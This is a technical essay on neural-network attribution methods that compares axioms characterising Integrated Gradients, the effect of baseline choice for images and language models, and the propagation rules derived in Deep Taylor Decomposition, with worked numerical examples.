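$$\gamma_1(t) = p_1 + t(q_1-p_1) + t(t-1)\big((p_1-p_2)^2+(q_1-q_2)^2\big)\,\mathrm{sgn}(q_1-p_1)$$

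and whose second coordinate has the same form. The last term vanishes when $p_1 = p_2$ and $q_1 = q_2$, so the path is straight wherever symmetry requires it. Otherwise it generally curves. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, the product $x_1x_2$ gets the scores $(0.229, 0.271)$ on this path, compared with $(0.25, 0.25)$ on the straight line.

The sign function does not always keep the path monotone, although Lerma and Lucas say it does. On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 1)$, the first coordinate initially falls below zero. Their conclusion still holds because other curves support it. If each feature has changed by $d_i\,t^{\,1+d_i^2}$ at time $t$, where $d_i$ is its total change, the path is always monotone, is usually curved, and keeps equal features equal.

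Lerma and Lucas call their own path artificial and see no reason to use one like it. They prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path that preserves symmetry. That preference is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying the straight line is the only such path.

### Conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies each of several sets of conditions. Each set includes at least one condition less familiar than completeness or linearity, so the value of each result depends on whether one accepts that condition.

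One result repairs the argument from symmetry by adding affine scale invariance, which extends the cost-sharing condition that units of measurement make no difference to units with different zero points, such as Fahrenheit and Celsius. Any problem can then be rescaled so that every feature that changes runs from 0 to 1. These features now start and end at the same values, so by symmetry they must move together along the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight line. Few people would object to independence from units, but the result covers only methods that use one monotone path. Shapley–Shubik, which is not such a method, also satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the practical ground that a single path takes less computation, which has no bearing on which scores are correct.

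Their other results compare Integrated Gradients with all attribution methods, including averages over paths. One of them uses proportionality, the condition from cost sharing that people pay in proportion to their demands if the cost depends only on the total. A single neuron shows what is at stake:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad x = (1, 3), \qquad x' = (0,0)$$

The output is 3. Without the threshold of 1, the features would contribute 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients reduces each contribution by a quarter, giving $(0.75, 2.25)$, while Shapley–Shubik subtracts 0.5 from each, giving $(0.5, 2.5)$. Proportionality favours Integrated Gradients. The condition is persuasive when people put money into a shared fund and the return depends on the total, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for features of a model. The full set of conditions also includes linearity,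 completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes instead of values. It applies to a feature's score per unit, which is the score divided by the amount the feature changed. If the slope of one function in $x_i$ is nowhere larger than the slope of another function in $x_j$ between the baseline and the input, then the score per unit of $x_i$ must not be larger than that of $x_j$. A feature that did not change must get zero. In the neuron above, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the scores per unit must be equal too. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 for both, while Shapley–Shubik gives 0.5 and 0.83. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this condition leaves only Integrated Gradients for smooth functions, and adding non-decreasing positivity extends the result to ReLU networks. It suits networks better than proportionality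 does, because it does not require the output to depend on a sum. But it compares features by their slopes, which Integrated Gradients averages, so someone who thinks that contribution means the effect of switching a feature on or off has no reason to accept it.

The last result specifies the scores for products of powers directly. At $(2,2)$ with a baseline of zero, the function $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ equals $2^{101}$. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of this to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is a factor 100 times and $x_2$ only once, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. The equal split is defensible, as it is for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, because the output needs both features, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it naive. Among methods for functions that equal their Taylor series, only Integrated Gradients both divides the scores in proportion to the powers and gives a function's Taylor approximations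 scores that approach those of the function itself.

All these results concern cases where the integral exists. Like $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink all along the diagonal, so the integral from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, apart from such cases, replacing every ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives scores that approach those of the original network as the approximation improves. Along the diagonal, the smoothed maximum gives scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$ however close the approximation is, although the maximum itself has no scores there.

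The condition that Sundararajan and colleagues gave for completeness has another gap besides paths along kinks. Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 instead of 1. ReLU networks avoid this problem because there is a limit to how steeply they can rise between any two points.

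Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They think the unusual axioms describe the situations in which Integrated Gradients is preferable, and they expect other properties to favour other methods in other situations.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat dividing credit along a given path and choosing the path as two separate problems. They define a feature's trace as its slope times its speed at each moment along the path, and require that a feature's score depend only on its own trace. They prove that, given a rich enough set of functions, the path integral is the only rule that meets this requirement along with completeness, linearity, dummy and independence from the overall speed of travel. A rich enough set includes a function in which feature $i$ has the same trace and the other features have none.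 The others get zero by the dummy axiom, so by completeness feature $i$ gets the whole change, which is the integral of its trace. Its score in the original function must be the same, because its trace is the same. The proof depends mostly on the requirement about traces, which already excludes methods that use anything outside the path. Someone who accepts that requirement has only the path left to choose, including its starting point.

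### The baseline

No axiom determines the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole prediction. They also want it to contain no signal, which a near-zero output does not guarantee. For example, an imperceptible change to a picture of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero, but with that picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because of how the heatmap looks, since a black baseline may show edges more cleanly.

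With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows the effect on a photograph of black jets, where Integrated Gradients gives the jets low importance although the network has to classify them. Completeness does not prevent this, because the other pixels' scores add up to the whole change in the network's output.

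The example neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $(2,1)$ shows how much the scores can change with the baseline. If the baseline is $(0,2)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −3 to 2 along the line, so the neuron is on for the last two fifths of it. Over the whole line, $x_1$ rises by 2 and $x_2$ falls by 1, so the scores are $(2 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.4,\ (-1)\cdot(-1)\cdot 0.4) = (1.6, 0.4)$.

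| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the scores for (0, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 2.13 | −0.13 |

All the baselines have an output of zero, so the recommended check cannot distinguish between them. The score of $x_2$ is negative if $x_2$ rises from the baseline to the input, positive if it falls, and zero if it stays the same. All these scores are correct, because each is measured from a different baseline. The pair $(1.6, 0.4)$ also appears in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. The positive score for $x_2$ was wrong there because they measured from zero, but it is correct when $x_2$ falls from 2.

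### Averaged baselines and altered paths

An obvious response is to use several baselines and average the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages over a black and a white baseline, so that black pixels can get a score from the white baseline. But averaging can make scores cancel. In the last row of the table, the two scores of $x_2$ nearly cancel, although $x_2$ affects the output in both comparisons.

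Expected Gradients uses training examples as baselines. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes it as replacing the single baseline with a distribution of baselines. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues adapt sensitivity(a), symmetry and the other axioms to such averages, and find that Expected Gradients satisfies the adapted versions. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one baseline to many. When the baselines are photographs, the network was trained on them, unlike a black image. But the points between two photographs are blends of the two, which are as unlike the training data as the dimmed images between a black baseline and a photograph, and perhaps more so.

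*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines placed on the straight line between the original baseline and the input. This is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the line. The gradient at the point $\alpha$ counts only for the baselines that lie before it, so its weight is $\alpha$ if the baselines are spread evenly. For the example neuron, the scores become $(1.78, -0.44)$. They sum to 1.33 rather than 2, and the missing 0.67 is the average output along the line minus the output at the original baseline. For the fireboat photograph, nearly all of the rise in the score happens in the first fifth of the line, where the weights are smallest. The pixel scores would therefore account for less than about a fifth of the prediction, which brings back part of the problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to solve.

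Other variants change the path. Lundstrom and colleagues describe one that starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur, which avoids bringing in an unrelated image. Blurring lightens a black pixel that is next to lighter ones, so the pixel can get a non-zero score. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network in order to reduce noise. It preserves symmetry for features whose values stay equal throughout the path. However, a path that depends on the network may violate linearity, because two networks and their sum may have three different paths.

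Salek and Enguehard also derive the path from the network. Their Geodesic Integrated Gradients uses a path that avoids steep regions as far as possible. Their motivating example is a small network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. The network is nearly flat except at the boundary between the classes, so they expect points deep inside the same half-moon to get scores of similar size. Integrated Gradients instead gives some points a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other, and the excess cancels so that the sum is still correct. This happens when the straight line from the baseline to the point runs mostly through the steep boundary region.

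On photographs from Pascal VOC, they masked the pixels that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They report that their method significantly outperformed the alternatives on both of their measures. This is evidence that it finds influential pixels, although masked pictures are unnatural. The method also highlights the black jets when the baseline is black. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image can get a nonzero score only if the path changes its value and then returns it to black. The path must therefore be non-monotone, like those Lundstrom and colleagues used as counterexamples.

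To support their method, Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that forbids cancellation, under which the absolute values of the scores must sum to the absolute change in the output. This is too strong, because there can be real evidence both for and against a prediction, and a method that could never show both would misdescribe even a linear model. For the model $2x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the slopes are constant, so every path gives the scores $(4, -1)$. Their absolute values sum to 5, but the output changes by 3. No path satisfies the axiom here, which is hard to reconcile with Salek and Enguehard's theorem that it holds whenever the path is a geodesic.

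Zhang and colleagues want a path that does not depend on the network being explained. They choose it by optimal transport, a theory of how to move one distribution of points onto another with the least total effort. They use it to move random noise onto the distribution of real images, and each image's path starts from the noise that ends up as that image. Ideally, every path is a straight line, so the method is Integrated Gradients with a different baseline for each input. In practice, they train a generative model to approximate the paths. They report that a further round of training made the scores more stable between training runs, and that removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered the output about as effectively as with other path methods. They do not claim that their paths are better in general.

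### Neutral inputs for language models

Choosing a baseline is harder for language models, because text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding, and Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline embedding to the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of all zeros. They conceded that this is not a valid input for a text network, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would, in the limit, have an embedding of zero.

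Later work has used many other baselines. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) defines four for the text model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the mean of all the embeddings. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token and describes it as neutral, although it signals that the text is over. *AxBench* (2025) uses a single space. For a related score of a model's internal layers, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token with token 0, the first entry in the model's vocabulary.

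*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a better-motivated baseline, but only for diffusion language models. These models learn by filling in masked tokens at any position, so the mask token comes to represent missing information. Models that predict one token after another have no such token. The paper also claims that the model was trained on every state along the path. That seems right for the two ends, but the points between them mix a mask with a word, and the model has not seen such mixtures because masking replaces a token completely.

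Several methods try to avoid or reduce such mixtures. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, moves each one to a nearby real word, and then adjusts the path to keep it monotone. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the baseline and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the components of a word's score then sum to the change in output from replacing that word with the baseline, a total that can also be computed by running the model twice, without gradients.

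The evidence on whether Integrated Gradients works for language models is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tried it with a baseline of zeros and found that it gave too much influence to tokens early in the text, hiding "Columbia", which the paper considers the decisive word for predicting a political label. The paper concludes that the method performs poorly on large language models because the path passes through inputs unlike those seen in training. But this relies on a human judgment about which word should matter, and the network's prediction may depend on other words. *GrAInS* (2025) compared Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, on language models and on models that also take images, and found it the most reliable of the three. The two papers used different comparison methods and tasks, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

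A problem like the one with black pixels also arises inside these models. *LIG* (2026) measures how much each token contributes to another token's representation within a layer. One of its baselines is the receiving token's own vector, which makes that token's contribution to itself zero by construction. The method instead estimates this contribution by taking the token's score under a baseline of zeros and rescaling it by the ratio of the other tokens' totals under the two baselines.

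Combining the scores for a word's embedding components into one number can also break the axioms. Summing the scores preserves completeness, but *AxBench* sums their absolute values, and *Jacobian Scopes* takes the length of the vector they form. Both methods discard the sign, so the word scores generally no longer sum to the change in output or satisfy linearity, even if the component scores do.

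## Deep Taylor Decomposition: deriving propagation rules from Taylor expansions

Like Integrated Gradients, Deep Taylor Decomposition measures a prediction relative to a reference point, but it uses a different point for each neuron and calculates it with a formula instead of leaving the choice to the user. Montavon and colleagues wanted to connect two families of explanation methods. Gradient methods analyse the whole network as one function, while methods such as LRP apply a rule at each neuron. The two views can coincide, as they do in backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, which can be read either as computing a gradient or as passing messages from layer to layer.

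### Taylor expansions and root points

Some functions are easy to divide among their inputs. If the output is a sum of separate terms, $f(x) = \sigma_1(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_d(x_d)$, each pixel can simply receive its own term. If the pixel also has an "off" value at which its term is zero, that relevance is the amount by which the output would fall if someone switched the pixel off. Neural networks rarely have this form, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network by a function that does have it. One picks a point $\tilde x$ and writes

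$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum is the slope at $\tilde x$ multiplied by how far that pixel is from its value at $\tilde x$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains everything the linear approximation leaves out. Most of it comes from pixels acting together, so it is hard to divide among them.

Montavon and colleagues consider outputs that are never negative, such as a probability or a count of objects, with zero meaning that the object is absent. They choose $\tilde x$ so that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, and call it a root point. The first term then disappears, and the sum accounts for the whole output apart from $\varepsilon$. The relevance of pixel $p$ is its term in the sum:

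$$R_p = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p)$$

For a linear model with no intercept, the zero input is a root and the remainder is zero, so the expansion at zero gives the products $w_i x_i$.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building among trees. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred until the network no longer detects it. The two pictures differ only where the building is, so the trees and the sky get no relevance.

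The scores depend heavily on the root. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the product $x_1x_2$ as an example of a function that a Taylor expansion explains badly, because near the origin the two inputs matter only jointly. At $(2, 3)$ the output is 6. At the root $(0, 0)$, both slopes are zero, so both inputs get zero relevance and the entire 6 stays in the remainder. The root $(0, 3)$ gives all 6 to $x_1$, and $(2, 0)$ gives all 6 to $x_2$.

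Montavon and colleagues prefer the root closest to the input, because it removes the object while changing as little else as possible. They add that at the nearest root of a smooth function, the gradient points in the same direction as $x - \tilde x$, so no relevance is negative. But if the output never goes below zero, a root is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope, so every relevance would be zero. A ReLU network avoids this problem because its nearest root lies on a kink where the output starts to rise, and the expansion uses the slope on the side where the output is positive.

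### Why one expansion of the whole network works badly

Finding the nearest root of a deep network requires searching for the smallest change to the image that brings the output to zero. The search takes many evaluations of the network, and it can get stuck before reaching the nearest root because the problem is not convex. When it succeeds on a large network, the root often looks identical to the original image, and the difference $x - \tilde x$ is a faint pattern that means nothing to a viewer, like the change that gave the microscope picture a score of zero for "elephant".

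The remainder causes a separate problem. In a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that these regions can be tiny in a deep network, so a valid root must be very close to the input. Outside the region, the gradient may be completely different, so the error has no bound.

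One root avoids both the search and the remainder. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming an image reduces the output proportionally and keeps the image in the same linear region. Expanding around an almost black copy of the image therefore gives relevances that are exactly gradient × input. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Negative scores made up 38% of the total relevance. They considered this far more than the share of pixels that count against the digit, although that share is a human judgment. They attributed the excess to the root being too unlike the image, but a closer root may not exist. In their two-dimensional illustration, only two of the seven linear regions contain a root nearer than the origin.

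Samek, Arras and colleagues think a single expansion can't be enough in any case. A deep network's prediction combines fine local details with patterns that span the whole image, and one linear approximation cannot capture both.

### One neuron at a time

Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately. A function with one input is enough to see what this changes:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad x = 2$$

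The output is $2 + 1 = 3$. The nearest root of the whole function is 0, and the slope just above it is 1 because only the first neuron is active there. A single expansion there gives $x$ a relevance of $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ and leaves the remaining 1 unassigned. With separate expansions, the first neuron has its root at 0 and assigns 2 to $x$. The second has its root at 1 and assigns $1 \cdot (2 - 1) = 1$, so together they account for the full output.

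A first-order Taylor expansion of a single active ReLU neuron has no remainder, because the neuron is linear all the way from the input to the root, the point where its output reaches zero. The root is also easy to compute, since it lies where a line from the input meets the flat boundary of the neuron's active region.

As in LRP, the output neuron starts with a relevance of $f(x)$, and each layer passes its relevance down to the one below. Suppose that the relevance $R_j$ of every neuron $j$ in some layer is a known function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below. One picks a root $\tilde x^{(j)}$ of that function for each $j$, takes the first-order terms, and adds up what each lower neuron receives:

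$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x^{(j)}}\,\big(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)}\big)$$

$R_j$ is a known function of the inputs in a network with one hidden layer, but Montavon and colleagues have to approximate it in deeper networks.

They judge the resulting heatmaps by three definitions:

- A heatmap is **conservative** if its scores sum to the output.
- It is **positive** if no score is ever negative.
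- It is **consistent** if it is both.

If every expansion is consistent, the finished heatmap is too. Consistency also means that an image with an output of zero gets a heatmap that is zero everywhere. Conservation alone would not guarantee this, because large positive and negative scores could cancel.

Positivity is a strong requirement. Montavon and colleagues state that it assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence, so no pixel can count against the object. It rules out the negative score that Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives $x_2$ in the example neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, where raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

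Consistency does not exclude the even split. Unlike Sundararajan and colleagues, Montavon and colleagues did not add further conditions to exclude it, because they thought it impossible in practice to write down every property that a meaningful heatmap should have. Instead, they expected the derivation to make the heatmap meaningful and used consistency to check the result.

### The rules for a one-layer network

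The simplest network to which they apply the method has one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that adds them up:

$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad f = \sum_j h_j, \qquad b_j \le 0$$

Because no bias is positive, every neuron outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, so each neuron has at least one root.

The step from the output to the hidden neurons has only one possible root. The sum of the $h_j$ must be zero at a root, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every $h_j$ must be zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each $h_j$ is 1, so the relevance of each hidden neuron equals its activation, $R_j = h_j$.

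The step from a hidden neuron to the inputs does leave a choice. A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. If it is on, its sum $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ is positive, and its roots on the boundary form a whole line in two dimensions, or a plane or its equivalent in more. To pick one, Montavon and colleagues start from the input and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron switches off:

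$$\tilde x = x + t\,v, \qquad t = -\frac{z_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}$$

Each input has then moved by $x_i - \tilde x_i = z_j v_i / \sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}$. Multiplying this by the slope $w_{ij}$, and using $z_j = R_j$, gives the share of the relevance that input $i$ receives:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}\,w_{i'j}}\;R_j$$

The shares sum to $R_j$ for every direction that reaches the boundary, so relevance is conserved. The bias receives no share because it is the same at the input and at the root. Positivity, however, depends on the direction, and it holds when no product $v_i w_{ij}$ has the opposite sign to the sum of these products. Montavon and colleagues derive each rule by substituting a particular direction into this formula, after checking that the path to the root contains only inputs that can occur.

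**The w²-rule.** If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root lies straight across the boundary, in the direction of the weights. Setting $v_i = w_{ij}$ gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

For the example neuron at $(2, 1)$, the squared weights are 4 and 1. The root is $(1.2, 1.4)$, and the output of 2 divides into $(1.6, 0.4)$. The proportions are the same for every input that activates the neuron, and only $R_j$ varies from image to image. Montavon and colleagues note that this resembles an older method that ranked a network's inputs by the absolute sizes of the weights and gave the same ranking for every image.

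The w²-rule can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at $(2, 0)$, and its nearest root is $(1.5, -0.5)$, so the rule assigns 0.5 to each input. If the inputs are activations from an earlier ReLU layer, they also cannot take the values at this root, because such activations are never negative.

**The z⁺-rule.** For non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues keep the root in the permitted range by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. These inputs shrink towards zero by a common factor, while the inputs with negative weights stay where they are. The neuron must switch off at some point, because with the positive contributions gone, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain. The direction is $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere, which gives

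$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

In the example, $x_1$ shrinks from 2 to 1 and $x_2$ stays at 1, so the root is $(1, 1)$, and the relevances are $(2, 0)$. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 0)$, the rule assigns the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, which is 0.

Without the limit on the biases, the rule can fail. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_1)$ outputs 1 at $x_1 = 1$, but it has no input with a positive weight. There is therefore no input to shrink, the denominator is zero, and the rule cannot redistribute the neuron's relevance.

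**The zᴮ-rule.** Pixels have a darkest value $l_i$ and a brightest value $h_i$, and preprocessing often shifts them so that $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$. Here Montavon and colleagues move the image towards the permitted corner that is worst for the neuron, with every pixel at its minimum where the weight is positive and at its maximum where the weight is negative. The neuron is certain to be off at that corner. The resulting rule is

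$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \big(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\big)}\,R_j$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ keep only the positive or only the negative part of a weight. With bounds of 0 and 3, the worst corner for the example neuron is $(0, 3)$. On the way there, the neuron switches off at $(4/3, 5/3)$, so the relevances are $(4/3, 2/3)$.

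The supplement to the paper also derives LRP's basic rule, without the bias in the denominators, by moving the input straight towards zero.

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule | (2, −1) | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds 0 and 3 | (2, −2) | (4/3, 5/3) | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| LRP's basic rule, without the bias | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | 8/3 | −2/3 |

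Each of the four rows sums to 2, the network's output. Montavon and colleagues prove that the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules are consistent for every one-layer network of this kind, as long as the inputs are in the range each rule was designed for. But the three rules give $x_2$ a fifth of the output, none of it, and a third, so consistency alone can't determine which is right.

The disagreement arises for the same reason that Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline. For a single neuron, expanding around a root gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients with that root as the baseline, because the slope is constant from the root to the input. The positive scores for $x_2$ therefore mean that $x_2$ is lower at the input than at the root, which raises the neuron's activation. Deep Taylor Decomposition thus replaces one baseline for the whole network with a separate baseline for each neuron,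 and it uses a geometric rule to choose them.

That choice can change which input is more relevant. If the upper bound on $x_2$ in the example were 9 instead of 3, the zᴮ-rule would give $(2/3, 4/3)$, making $x_2$ more relevant than $x_1$ even though the neuron and its input are the same. Black and white are natural bounds for pixels, but many other kinds of data have no such limits.

The permitted range does not fully determine the rule either. The example neuron's nearest root, $(1.2, 1.4)$, has both coordinates between 0 and 3, so it is permitted under all three assumptions about the inputs. The z⁺- and zᴮ-rules nevertheless use roots that are slightly farther away. Montavon and colleagues explain that finding the nearest permitted root can be difficult in general, so they search along a segment where a simple formula always works. They make this choice for convenience, but it affects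 the scores.

### A derivation for a rule chosen by hand

The z⁺-rule is the same as LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 when no input is negative and the αβ-rule leaves out the bias. This is because, for nonnegative inputs, the positive part of a contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ is $x_i$ times the positive part of the weight. Bach and colleagues had offered these values of α and β as one option among many.

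The derivation gives this rule's scores a definite meaning for each neuron. Montavon and colleagues describe the search for the root as "slowly removing the excitatory inputs" until the neuron switches off. An input's share is the part of the resulting drop that comes from shrinking that input, and the shares add up exactly to the total drop. Before this, the rule's defenders could say only that it conserved relevance and produced reasonable pictures. The same formula later appeared in another explanation method, excitation backprop.

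The derivation does not cover α = 2 and β = 1, the setting that Samek and colleagues recommended for its sharp heatmaps. That setting fails positivity because it creates negative relevance whenever a neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. LRP's basic rule also fails positivity, although it can be derived from a Taylor expansion around its own root. The expansion yields both the basic rule and the approved rules in the table, so only the requirement for positive scores separates them.

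Even absurd methods can be derived from a Taylor expansion around a root point. Moving the example input in the direction $(0.5, -1)$ switches the neuron off at $(1.5, 2)$, and expanding around that point gives the even split, $(1, 1)$. To justify a rule, one therefore needs a reason to search in the chosen direction, as well as a Taylor expansion.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, look for this reason in the data rather than in the permitted range of the inputs. They assume that the data combine a signal the neuron has learned to detect with distractors it has learned to cancel. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, and a second records only the hum. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ recovers the voice by subtraction. Its two weights are equal in magnitude, even though the second microphone doesn't record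 the voice.

If the voice has a strength of 1 and the hum a strength of 3, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The w²-rule divides the output equally between the microphones. LRP's basic rule gives $(4, -3)$, which is mostly due to the hum. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the search should follow the direction in which the signal changes the data. A louder voice affects only the first microphone, so that direction is $(1, 0)$ and the first microphone gets the whole output. The z⁺-rule happens to give the same result in this case.

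On this view, each choice of direction implies an assumption about the data. LRP's basic rule assumes that all of the input is informative and none of it is noise. The w²-rule assumes that the signal lies along the weights, which is often false because the weights also have to cancel the distractors. Kindermans and colleagues proposed estimating the direction from the data instead, by measuring how each input varies with the neuron's sum.

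Kindermans and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, using a network with 200 hidden neurons and adding more and more random noise to the pixels. The basic rule gave crisp heatmaps of clean digits, partly because it multiplies by the input, which was zero in the background. Its heatmaps deteriorated as the noise grew, while those from the estimated directions, and from a variant of the w²-rule restricted to non-zero inputs, changed much less. These comparisons were preliminary and were made by eye on a few digits. The microphone argument is stronger, because in that example we know which input carries the signal.

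### The one-layer experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on the kind of network they had derived them for. Each image was 28 pixels high and 56 wide and showed two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The other digit was always between 4 and 9 and served as a distraction. The network had 1,568 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and one output. They kept its biases at or below zero throughout training. They trained it to output 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 otherwise, so that every positive image would have about the same total relevance to distribute.

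They compared four methods:

- Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the square of its derivative. One can read it as a Taylor expansion around a point extremely close to the input, where nearly all of the output stays in the constant term $f(\tilde x)$ and never reaches the pixels.
- Nearest-root Taylor decomposition expands the whole network at once. In place of an exact root, Montavon and colleagues used the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value.
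- Deep Taylor Decomposition with the w²-rule expands each hidden neuron around its nearest root.
- Deep Taylor Decomposition with the zᴮ-rule does the same with roots inside the pixel range, which ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white.

To check conservation, they plotted the sum of the pixel scores against the network's output, with one point per image. A conservative method puts every point on the diagonal. To check positivity, they drew a histogram of the individual pixel scores and looked for values below zero.

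| Method | Conservation | Positivity | Heatmaps, as Montavon and colleagues describe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Does not distribute the output | Positive by definition | Incomplete and uneven, with considerable relevance at the empty border |
| Nearest-root Taylor | Loses a large fraction of the relevance | Mostly positive | Selective, but not fully complete |
| w²-rule | Conservative | Positive | Blurred, and not perfectly aligned with the digits |
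| zᴮ-rule | Conservative | Positive | Blurred, but complete and well aligned |

Montavon and colleagues had already proved that the two deep Taylor rules give perfect results for this type of network. The perfect results in the plots are therefore not really evidence for the rules, but they confirm that the software matches the proofs.

The loss of relevance under nearest-root Taylor is more informative. Stopping at a tenth of the output can explain a loss of at most 10% of the output. The rest must come from the Taylor remainder, as in the two-neuron example, where one neuron was already off at the root. In a network that sums ReLU neurons, the slope can only grow from the root to the input, so a single expansion never assigns too much relevance and usually assigns too little. Here a large fraction was lost with just one hidden layer, which supports expanding each neuron separately.

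The heatmaps provide a weak test with a known answer, since the second digit contains no information about which small digit is present. All four methods assigned most of the relevance to the digit that the network had to detect, so this test does not separate them. Montavon and colleagues preferred the zᴮ-rule because its heatmaps covered the whole digit and followed its shape. In the histograms, it also had fewer very large scores than the methods based on the nearest root, because it spreads relevance over more pixels. It is debatable whether a good explanation should be spread out, since in the earlier comparison of LRP with deconvolution, having heatmaps sparse enough to compress well was treated as an advantage of LRP.

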